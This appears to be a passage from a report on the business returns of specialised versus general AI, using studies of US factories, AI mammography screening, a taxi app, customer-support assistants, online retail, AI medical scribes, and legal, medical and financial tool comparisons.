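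McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' productivity loss to these abandoned practices. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put the share at about one-third, which is probably more accurate. The newer figure comes from dividing one percentage loss (32%) by another (68%), but percentage losses can't simply be added together. On a logarithmic scale, where losses can be added, the share is about 35%. Both figures depend on the fragile instrument and on a separate estimate of the value of good management from an experiment in Indian factories.

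AI may benefit a company even if it lowers productivity at the plant that uses it. In firms with several plants, AI at some plants appeared to raise productivity at the others by about 40%, according to another instrumental-variable estimate. An effect that large is hard to believe, but some gain is plausible if plants share what they learn. A company that judged its AI only by results at the plant where it was installed could then underestimate the return.

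Nearly all the AI in this study did a defined industrial job, often using years of production data. It still lowered productivity at first, and the data do not show how long the average firm took to recover the loss. Generative AI's slow start is therefore weak evidence that firms chose the wrong kind of AI.

### When predictive analytics raised productivity

An earlier study of American factories found more positive results. *The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) used another Census Bureau survey, of more than 30,000 plants, to study predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast from past data. These include simpler models than the self-learning systems that the later survey counted as AI. The working-paper version reports that plants using predictive analytics had up to $918,000 more in sales than competitors with similar inputs that did not use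 it.

The timing of the gains suggested that the analytics had caused them. *Predictive analytics pays off with complementary investments* (2021), from the University of Toronto's business school, reports that firms prompted to adopt analytics by outside circumstances also performed better, which suggests the same.

But the gains appeared only at plants that had at least one of three things: a large stock of computer equipment, educated workers, or a production process suited to prediction. McElheran and colleagues explain that plants with such a process make large volumes of a few products. Data about past production is useful to a bottling plant that fills the same bottle millions of times, because its future production will be similar. More data about old orders may not help much with the next one at a workshop that makes a different part for every customer.

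Some firms had bought analytics software that was narrow enough, but they weren't ready to use it because they had none of the three. McElheran called this misalignment puzzling and "quite costly in the firms we observe".

The advantage is also hard to find in the later data. By 2021, nearly 65% of plants used predictive analytics, and those that used more of it were no more productive than similar plants that used less. That analysis was designed to measure the effect of AI, so it does not properly test the earlier finding. The average effect could be zero because plants without the right conditions cancel out those that have them. Or the early users' lead may have disappeared as their competitors bought the same tools, much as Hitt and Brynjolfsson found that computers raised productivity without raising profits.

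### Better breast screening at about the same cost

Medical imaging provides the strongest evidence that a specialised model can do a narrow job well. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a model trained on more than 200,000 examinations scored each mammogram for risk, sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas.

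Earlier analyses had found that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The main question was whether AI would also reduce interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in January.

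| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (82 cases against 93), which news reports described as a reduction. Chance could explain the difference, because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it succeeded, because 1.18 is below 1.20. The higher sensitivity is statistically significant. Together with the lighter workload, these are excellent results for a tool that does one job.

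These results are clinical and operational, and the financial return is much less impressive. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, calculated the return using costs from Linköping University Hospital, which uses the same software. A radiologist reads about 29 mammograms an hour, so each reading costs €2.70. The hospital uses two readers for the riskiest 30% of examinations and one for the rest, which saves 0.7 readings per examination. That saving is worth €1.89, about the same as the AI licence, which costs €1.90 per examination.

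The saving on radiologists' time therefore goes almost entirely to the software supplier. Lyth and colleagues estimate that AI adds €552 to the cost of screening 1,000 women over their lifetimes. If the hospital made a small change to the workflow and used two readers only for the riskiest 10%, as in MASAI, the same model at the same price would make screening €5,394 cheaper.

Lyth and colleagues still conclude that AI saves the health system €59,320 per 1,000 women, because earlier detection makes treatment cheaper. This saving depends on their assumption that AI cuts interval cancers roughly in half. MASAI's results, published six months later, show a 12% reduction, with a confidence interval that extends only to a 35% reduction. AI could still reduce treatment costs by finding cancers one screening round earlier, but the €59,320 estimate is probably too high. A radiology department that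 pays for the licence may not receive any of the saving, since other parts of the hospital provide the treatment.

The workload saving is also small relative to radiologists' total work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated that reading screening mammograms takes up 9% of radiologists' time at Norway's breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce that to 4.5%, saving the equivalent of about three full-time radiologists nationwide. If AI led doctors to call back 5.5% of women for further tests instead of 3.2%, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI had saved. The rate of false alarms hardly changed in MASAI, so this is a risk to monitor rather than a forecast.

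British estimates depend even more on how hospitals use the AI. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled several arrangements for the national screening programme. Replacing one of the two readers with AI saved £31 per woman over her lifetime. Keeping both readers and adding AI cost about £73 more per woman. The health gain was so small that each extra year of life in full health cost over £317,000, compared with the study's threshold of £20,000 for good value.

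Narrow models also need upkeep. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers running Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites had to reset the score at which it flags a case, because the images differed too much from the earlier data. Hospitals have to pay staff to notice such shifts, and the licence price does not include that cost.

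### Finding passengers in Yokohama

A prediction's benefit is easier to turn into money when the worker earns a share of each sale. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied an app that predicts where taxi drivers will find customers and suggests a route. The developer gave it free to drivers in Yokohama, Japan, in December 2019. The researchers analysed 62,309 searches for a passenger by 520 drivers.

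Drivers turned the app on when customers were scarce, so searches lasted longer on average with it on (15.6 minutes) than with it off (11.7 minutes). To avoid blaming the app for this difference, the researchers compared each driver's searches with and without it, allowing for the district, date and hour. They also checked the result by using where the previous passenger got out, since passengers choose their own destinations and drivers were more likely to want help in unfamiliar areas.

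The app shortened drivers' searches for customers by 5% on average. Drivers who had been slow to find customers gained 7%, while the best drivers gained almost nothing, presumably because they already knew where to go. The value of a narrow tool can therefore depend on who uses it, and a firm with mostly excellent drivers would have little reason to buy the app.

The drivers spent about 58% of their working time looking for customers, so a 5% cut in search time would free about 2.9% of their day. That is enough for roughly 3% more fares, if there are enough customers. Drivers in the trial kept 45% to 60% of their fares, so their employers would have received about half of the extra revenue. The trial included about 6% of the city's taxi drivers, and some of their extra passengers may otherwise have ridden with other drivers. If every driver had the app, the gain per driver could be smaller.

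Most of the potential gain was lost because drivers had the app on in only 5% of searches. At that rate, the app saved less than 0.2% of the working day across all drivers. *AI narrows the productivity gap* (University of Tokyo, 2025) notes that many of the less skilled drivers, who had the most to gain, did not use it. The trial had no licence fee, so its ROI can't be calculated, but if a taxi company had paid for all 520 drivers, 319 of the licences would have gone unused.

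## Generative AI built into a single job

A firm can give a general model a job as narrow as the taxi app's. If generative AI brings higher returns in such a job than as an office assistant, how a firm uses AI may matter more than which type it buys. The best evidence comes from customer support, online retail and doctors' note-taking, where several studies measured finished work or sales as well as time saved.

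These studies don't fully separate the effect of building AI into a single job from the effect of specialising the model. The developers of both customer-support assistants described below started with a general language model and trained it further on support chats, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training.

### Fifteen percent more problems solved

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large business-software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from American small-business owners by chat. An AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT read each conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Workers could send, edit or ignore its suggestions. Its developers had trained the model on past chats labelled by outcome and by whether a top performer had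 handled them.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people were available to train staff, and the budget capped the number of licences. Managers also sent members of the same team to different training sessions so that customers would not have to wait. As a result, teammates got the assistant in different months, so the researchers could compare each worker's change in output with that of colleagues who did not yet have it.

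Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour and workers who never got it resolved 1.7, a gap of 47%, but the first group had been faster to begin with. After adjusting for differences between individuals, their experience and the time of year, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gain at 0.3 problems an hour, or 15%. Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

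Managers chose who got the assistant first, so the rollout was not random. However, the company also ran a small randomised pilot with about 50 workers. The 22 whom the researchers could identify as having the assistant gained about as much as workers in the main study.

Nearly all of the benefit went to weaker and newer staff. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. This is probably because the model was trained on the best workers' chats, so its suggestions helped novices use those workers' methods but offered little new to the best workers themselves, whose resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. When a software fault took the assistant offline, workers who had used it still did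 better than they had before they got it, which suggests that novices learned something lasting.

The same assistant would therefore be worth more to a firm with high staff turnover, which has more novices to help than a firm whose staff stay for a decade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of support workers leave each year and that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000.

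With a 15% gain, the company could answer the same number of questions in 13% fewer hours. The researchers had no data on wages or total staffing, so they couldn't tell whether it did. The company bought some of its support from outside contractors, and a firm can usually cut contractors' hours more easily than those of salaried employees. More of the saving may have reached profit than with an AI office assistant, though this is an inference.

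### Faster chats at Alibaba, but no fewer repeat contacts

A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found much smaller gains in speed. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked for Alibaba at the time of writing, studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job, who dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. For four weeks in January and February 2024, 2,895 randomly chosen workers had an assistant, based on Alibaba's own Qwen language models, that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

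| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer's rating, out of 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers who came back with the same problem within three days | 38% | No change | No change |

The effect of access is the difference made by offering workers the assistant, whether or not they use it. About 18% of those offered it never used it, and on an average day workers used its suggestions in 29% of their chats. The effect of use is the estimated difference between using it in no chats and using it in all of them.

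Newer and lower-rated workers used the assistant more, so Ni and colleagues based the effect of use on the random assignment, as in the Copilot trial:

effect of use = effect of access / increase in use due to access

Access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.042 points and use of the assistant by 22.8 percentage points, so the effect of using it is 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 points. This calculation is valid only if access changes nothing for people who ignore the assistant, and the researchers found no sign that access affected them.

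A firm deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs to know the effect of access, because it will also pay for licences that go unused. The effect of use is more relevant to a manager who wants to know what better training or encouragement might add, but it probably overstates that gain. Workers used the suggestions more often when the assistant had identified the problem correctly, so getting them to use it in the remaining chats would probably help less.

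Access shortened the average chat by about five seconds. Taobao, the Alibaba marketplace where the experiment took place, received about 400,000 requests a day for this kind of chat. If every worker gained as much, the saving would be roughly 570 hours of chat time a day. Workers handled about 2.7 chats at once, so the saving in paid time would be nearer 210 hours. This is a useful amount for a company of Alibaba's size, but a shop with 400 daily requests would save only about 13 minutes of paid time a day.

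Customers rated the service more highly but came back with the same problem just as often, so the company still had to handle those repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't change what workers were allowed to offer. A customer who wanted a refund outside the rules was still refused, but more quickly and in better wording. A company that looked only at ratings would have wrongly concluded that it was solving more problems.

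Both assistants did the same kind of job, but one raised output by 15% and the other shortened chats by about 1%. The American company's chats were long technical investigations in which a good suggestion could save several minutes. At Alibaba, workers needed only about half a minute to identify the problem, and some then had to wait for a seller's reply or approval of a solution. So a narrow job doesn't guarantee a large gain, even when the model is suited to it.

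### The decline among Alibaba's best workers

The effects at Alibaba varied widely between workers. Ni and colleagues divided workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth, where repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best workers' routines. When these workers used it, they replied more slowly, had more customers return within ten minutes and spent more time in other customers' chats. The evidence for the last effect is weak, because it was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers found little support for other explanations, such as harder cases or blind trust in bad suggestions. The best workers used the assistant in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the bottom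 fifth.

The size of these effects is open to doubt. People with unusually low ratings one month tend to do better the next, and people with unusually high ratings tend to do worse. Among workers with the assistant, ratings in the bottom fifth rose by 0.80 points, and the estimated effect of access is 0.81. If that estimate is right, ratings for similar workers without the assistant barely rebounded, which would be surprising. Some of the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top may therefore be ordinary fluctuation. A small loss of quality among top performers is still plausible, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found one at a different company.

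A firm can offer the assistant to new staff first and make it optional for its best people, as long as it tracks repeat contacts as well as ratings.

### Seven uses at one online retailer

Customer-support studies rarely measure sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured them at a large cross-border online marketplace. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company ran a randomised experiment on each of seven uses of generative AI, with 30,000 to 13.7 million customers or products per experiment. One of the researchers worked for the company and two were its consultants.

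| Use of generative AI | What it was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no help was available | Sales +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | Sales +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | The existing text, if any | Sales +2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages for phones | About 2,000 messages by staff | Sales +1.6%, not significant |
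| Rewriting product titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | Sales −4.5%, not significant |
| Contesting customers' payment disputes | Sellers, then a few outsourced workers | Success rate +15% |
| Translating live support chats | Support in English only | Satisfaction +5.2% |

The last two results come from the company's own analysts, who did not report whether chance could explain them. The other five are more reliable, and three of them show a clear increase in sales. More shoppers bought something, but they did not spend more per purchase. They also did not return more goods, which makes it less likely that the AI led people to make purchases they regretted.

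The gains depended heavily on what the AI replaced. The chatbot's 16.3% gain came from a comparison with customers who had nobody to ask. In a further experiment, the company compared human support with a chatbot that could pass difficult questions to a person. Customers with the chatbot spent 11.5% more, a result significant only at the 10% level. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% where the original had fewer than 50 words, but had no significant effect where it was longer. A retailer whose products already have good descriptions is therefore unlikely to gain much from new ones.

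Access and use also differ for the marketing messages. Because the company was being cautious, only about 40% of the customers assigned to AI-written messages received one. If those 40% were a random selection, the gain among recipients would be about 4% rather than 1.6%. The number of buyers rose significantly, by 3%, but purchases were so rare and varied so much in value that the effect on total sales is unclear.

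Products with AI-written advert titles got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues blame the model, which was not trained for advertising and left out words that shoppers search for. They conclude that such training is important, which may be true, but the company did not test a trained version against an untrained one. Google may also have shown the AI-written titles less often for its own reasons. The effect on sales is too uncertain to rule out a gain of about 3%.

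Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive results together added $4.63 to $5.18 in sales per customer per year. The chatbot had by far the larger percentage effect, but search accounted for just over half of the total because people search much more often than they ask for help. The estimate is generous because they assume that the gains last all year and don't overlap, leave out the unsuccessful advert titles, and apply the search result to customers in general, although the company had picked three languages that its old system served badly.

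Extra sales aren't profit either. If the company kept a tenth of each sale, an extra $5 in sales per customer would earn it 50 cents before paying for the AI. The researchers did not report what the seven systems cost to build and run, so nobody can calculate an ROI from their results. Still, these experiments are some of the strongest evidence that generative AI can raise a firm's revenue, which the office-assistant and coding trials did not measure.

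### AI notes for doctors

An AI scribe is a specialised product that records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the medical record. Hospitals already log how long doctors spend on notes.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of two such products at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months, 238 doctors in 14 specialties had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla, or to neither. Doctors with Nabla cut their time on each note by 9.5% compared with doctors who had neither, while the 1.7% reduction with DAX was not statistically significant. The two confidence intervals overlap widely, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is better. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so these figures again measure the effect of having access to a scribe, and using one in every visit might save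 more time. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* adds that results from one academic centre over a short period may not apply elsewhere.

A second randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system, found larger savings. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 doctors and other practitioners started using Abridge's scribe in three waves, in random order. The median participant used it for 71% of notes. Once the researchers excluded a few extreme values, the reduction in time on notes was about 20 minutes per eight-hour day, and the reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant. All the participants had said they were willing to use the scribe, which probably helps explain why they used it much more than the doctors at UCLA.

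In both trials, doctors' well-being improved more clearly than their use of time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of research on AI scribes, reports a 0.44-point reduction in burnout in the Wisconsin trial, on what Afshar and Baumann describe as a five-point scale. The share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. At UCLA, scores for burnout and workload improved with both products, even though only one clearly saved time. The UCLA researchers treat these as secondary results that need confirmation. Everyone in the trials knew whether they had a scribe, so hope or novelty may have influenced their answers.

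Results without a control group are harder to interpret. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days, but some might have felt better anyway. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout. Most participants in that pilot said they saved hours each week outside clinic time, but the hospital's records showed that even the heaviest users spent an average of 13.6 minutes less per day on notes.

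### From shorter notes to hospital revenue

A hospital earns money from a scribe if doctors see more patients, bill more for each one or need less paid help. The evidence on patient numbers and billing comes from observational studies, in which doctors mostly chose for themselves whether to use a scribe.

The largest study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 at the same institutions who did not, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. Users spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw about half a patient more per week. A doctor with four such days a week would save 64 minutes. If a visit takes half an hour, about 15 of those minutes, or roughly a quarter, would go to extra patients. The researchers suggest that doctors spent some of the remaining time checking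 notes, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. Patients may benefit from that work, but a hospital often can't bill for it.

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doctors who used an AI scribe billed for 5.8% more work than other doctors, measured in the units that American insurers use to set payments. UCSF values this at about $3,044 a year per doctor. If the scribe caused the whole increase, it would break even at a price of about $254 a month per doctor, ignoring the cost of treating the extra patients. Visits rose by only 2.8%, so about half of the increase came from billing more per visit, possibly because doctors were recording work they used to leave out. The hospital gains either way, but insurers and patients pay for it, and doctors are not necessarily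 treating patients faster.

The clearest financial gain came from replacing remote human scribes, which cut spending directly. After the Wisconsin trial, the health system extended the AI scribe to 556 practitioners. The number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and Afshar and Baumann report that spending on them fell by $4.4 million. That figure may not subtract the cost of the AI, and it did not come from the randomised trial.

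A hospital without human scribes has no such bill to cut. Replacing human scribes with AI can also make doctors spend longer on notes. In a pilot described in the review of emergency medicine, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Whether an AI scribe saves or adds time can therefore depend on who wrote a hospital's notes before.

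### What the successful uses have in common

Most of the successful uses involved a task that staff or customers repeated thousands of times. The company already had a measure of success, such as problems resolved per hour or sales per customer, and could see a change within days or weeks. These features may not have caused the success.

None of these studies tested that. Testing it would mean varying one feature while keeping the others the same, for example by giving the same model to similar departments with and without a measure of success. Fang and colleagues came closest, because one technical team built all seven systems at one company. But the seven uses differed in the task, the customers, what the AI replaced and how the company measured success.

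The unsuccessful advert titles had all three features. The company tested them on 1.2 million products, already counted views, clicks and sales, and had results in 12 days. Researchers need high volume and good measurement to run a large trial, so these features would be common in published studies even if they had no effect on whether AI works.

The case for high volume is based less on experiments than on fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more customers. Quick measurement lets a firm drop a bad use before spending much on it, which can raise the return on a group of projects without making any one of them work better.

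The studies offer firmer evidence that AI helped most where the existing work was weakest. Within the same deployment, novices gained more than experts, and products with little or no description gained more than products with a good one.

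## Direct comparisons of specialised tools and general models

A firm that has chosen a job for AI can buy a product made for its profession, train its own model or use a general model. Researchers have compared these options on the same tasks in law, medicine and finance. The results have depended heavily on when the tests were run, because general models change every few months. The legal and medical tests mostly involve specialised products, many of which are built on a general model, while the tests on financial text and numerical data mostly involve specialised models.

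### Errors in legal research products

Lawyers have to cite real authorities, but language models sometimes invent them. Legal publishers responded with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of documents and the model writes its answer from what the search finds.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested three such products: Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before testing. Some were on general doctrine, some were on points where courts disagreed or the law had changed, and 22 contained a false premise. They also put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no documents to search.

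An answer counted as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support its claims. The vendors used narrower definitions. LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which could be true as long as every link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet that standard.

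The three legal products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate of the three, and it appears to run on GPT-4. If so, access to a legal library reduced the model's hallucination rate by about ten percentage points. This estimate is rough because Westlaw may also have used a different version of the model or better instructions.

The remaining errors were hard to spot. When asked about a judge who never existed, one product linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. Confirming that the case existed would not have exposed the error, so the product's citations saved less checking than they appeared to.

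A law firm that didn't use a specialised tool would no longer use GPT-4 without search. But newer general models have not solved the problem of invented citations by themselves. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 several times. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of this research, tests of legal AI cover few products and appear more slowly than the products change.

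### A legal product and a reasoning model in the same trial

Legal work involves more than answering research questions accurately. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which law students did six realistic assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. They worked without AI, with the 2024 version of the legal product Vincent AI, or with o1-preview, an early general model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) gives detailed results from the working paper, which covered 127 students.

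| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on the four assignments that improved | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Reduction in time, on five assignments | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 3 | 11 |

The general model raised quality more, and only it deepened the legal analysis, on three assignments. Vincent AI led to fewer hallucinations. If the students divided their assignments evenly, they did about 250 with each tool, so hallucinations were rare with both and the difference amounts to a few cases. Neither tool improved work on the one transactional task, a non-disclosure agreement.

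How a firm should weigh the two results depends on the cost of an error. Suppose an invented citation that gets through costs $10,000 in sanctions, wasted hours and lost goodwill. On the trial's figures, 250 assignments with o1-preview would contain eight more hallucinations than 250 with Vincent AI. If checking caught all but one of the eight, the extra cost would be $40 per assignment, and better analysis could easily be worth that. If checking caught none, the extra cost would be $320 per assignment.

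Schwarcz and colleagues expected that combining the two technologies would give the best results, and vendors have since combined them. Buyers therefore no longer have to choose between the two designs the trial compared.

### Equal accuracy, better sources

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a legal research comparison published in October 2025, is more useful to a buyer because its version of ChatGPT could search the web. In July 2025, Vals, a company that tests AI models, put 200 US legal research questions from law firms to ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

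The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy on the questions they answered, and ChatGPT also scored 80%. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on source quality, but sources counted for 40% of the overall mark, so this lead added only about 2.4 points to their overall score. All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, ahead of the lawyers at 69%.

ChatGPT cited better sources than the legal products only on questions that needed the most recent information. It could search the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases. It was also the only participant whose scores did not fall on questions involving several jurisdictions, although there were only 14 of these.

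The three legal products may not represent the market. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, and *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals also asked each question as a single prompt with no follow-up, and did not use the products' special workflows. A lawyer who buys a product partly for those workflows would learn little about their value from these scores.

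The distinction between suppliers of specialised tools and suppliers of general models has also become less clear. In October 2026, Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal, which adds more than 20 legal skills to its general assistant. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts Microsoft as the fourth AI giant to build a legal offering in five months.

### Two medical studies with opposite winners

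Two studies from June 2026 compared specialised medical products with recent general models and reached opposite conclusions. Both included OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from medical literature and gives references.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a product from the publisher of a widely used medical reference. The general models did better than both products on two standard benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench, and on 100 questions that doctors had asked in practice. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence on every measure.

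| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Where the doctors' questions came from | A corporate ChatGPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Doctors who graded the answers | 12, at one institution | 149, in 36 states |
| How they graded | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
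| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

OpenEvidence won against newer versions of GPT and Claude than the ones it had lost to, so newer models could explain the reversal only if OpenEvidence itself had improved. The source of the questions is a more likely reason. Each kind of tool did better on questions that doctors had chosen to put to it, and doctors may take quick factual questions to OpenEvidence and less well-defined problems to ChatGPT. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model.

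The choice of graders also mattered. Both studies used questions from HealthBench, but general models won when a panel of three AI models judged the answers, and OpenEvidence won when doctors did. Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat their doctors' comparisons and found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The AI judges still tended to pick the same overall winner as the doctors, so biased judging may explain only part of the difference between the studies' results.

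Feng and colleagues summarised the preferences as a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

OpenEvidence scored +25% for accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2% each, and GPT-5.5 −21%. In direct comparisons with GPT-5.5, doctors called OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time and less accurate 15%, and saw no difference in 40%. GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

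The doctors gave preferences, typically after about two minutes, and nobody checked the answers against a reference. OpenEvidence emailed the surveys and paid the doctors. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted finished the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The independent authors designed the analysis in advance and published the questions and ratings, so the result is easier to check than Oermann's, whose full set of questions was not public.

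OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine*, which published Oermann's study, to retract it. The company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says the researchers made the required disclosures. OpenEvidence also objected, reasonably, that general models may have seen the benchmark questions in training. By September, however, the company was promoting its own new model's perfect score on the MedQA benchmark, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

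Even a perfect exam score would be weak evidence of how well a model handles real patients' cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language material. The models scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on knowledge of medical guidelines but between 0.18 and 0.45 on real laboratory cases. They were fairly good at finding the relevant facts about a patient but poor at matching those facts to evidence or making a recommendation.

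Developers' own tests deserve even more caution, because the developer's system usually wins. In *GastroGPT*, a specialised model for stomach and bowel disease scored 8.1 out of 10 on ten simulated cases, against 7.0 for the best of three early chatbots. *DeepER-Med* (2026) reports that its developers' system gave highly accurate answers to 77 of 100 questions, against 69 for the best of three rivals, including OpenEvidence and OpenAI's Deep Research. With 100 questions, chance might explain that gap.

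None of these studies measured patient outcomes or financial effects. A hospital could use them to rule out a poor tool but not to estimate a return.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In finance, GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT, Bloomberg's own language model, on some tasks but not others. Bloomberg announced its model at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's results with Bloomberg's published scores. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%.

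The specialised model still did better than the general model at picking out the names of people, companies and places in financial agreements, but a much simpler statistical model trained only for that task beat both. So even in 2023, a model trained for a single task could win if the task was narrow enough, while training a large language model on a whole field's text gave a weaker advantage.

GPT-4 was a more capable model in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of financial training. Bloomberg's data may still have been valuable, since a general model could search the same data when it answers.

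### Predictions from tables and time series

Specialised models have kept a clearer lead on numerical data, such as payment records or daily sales. The standard method for tables is gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a payment exceeds $500. Boosting adds many small trees, training each one to reduce the errors left by the trees before it:

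new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × next tree's correction

The learning rate is a small number that limits how much any single tree can change the result. The model can be trained on millions of past cases and then score a new one in a fraction of a second.

A language model can process the same record as text, but only a limited number of past cases fit into its prompt. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023) found that a language model competed best with boosted trees when there were very few examples. General knowledge helped in those cases, because a model trained on text about diabetes needs fewer patient records to learn that blood sugar matters. But most firms that want to predict fraud or demand already have thousands of examples.

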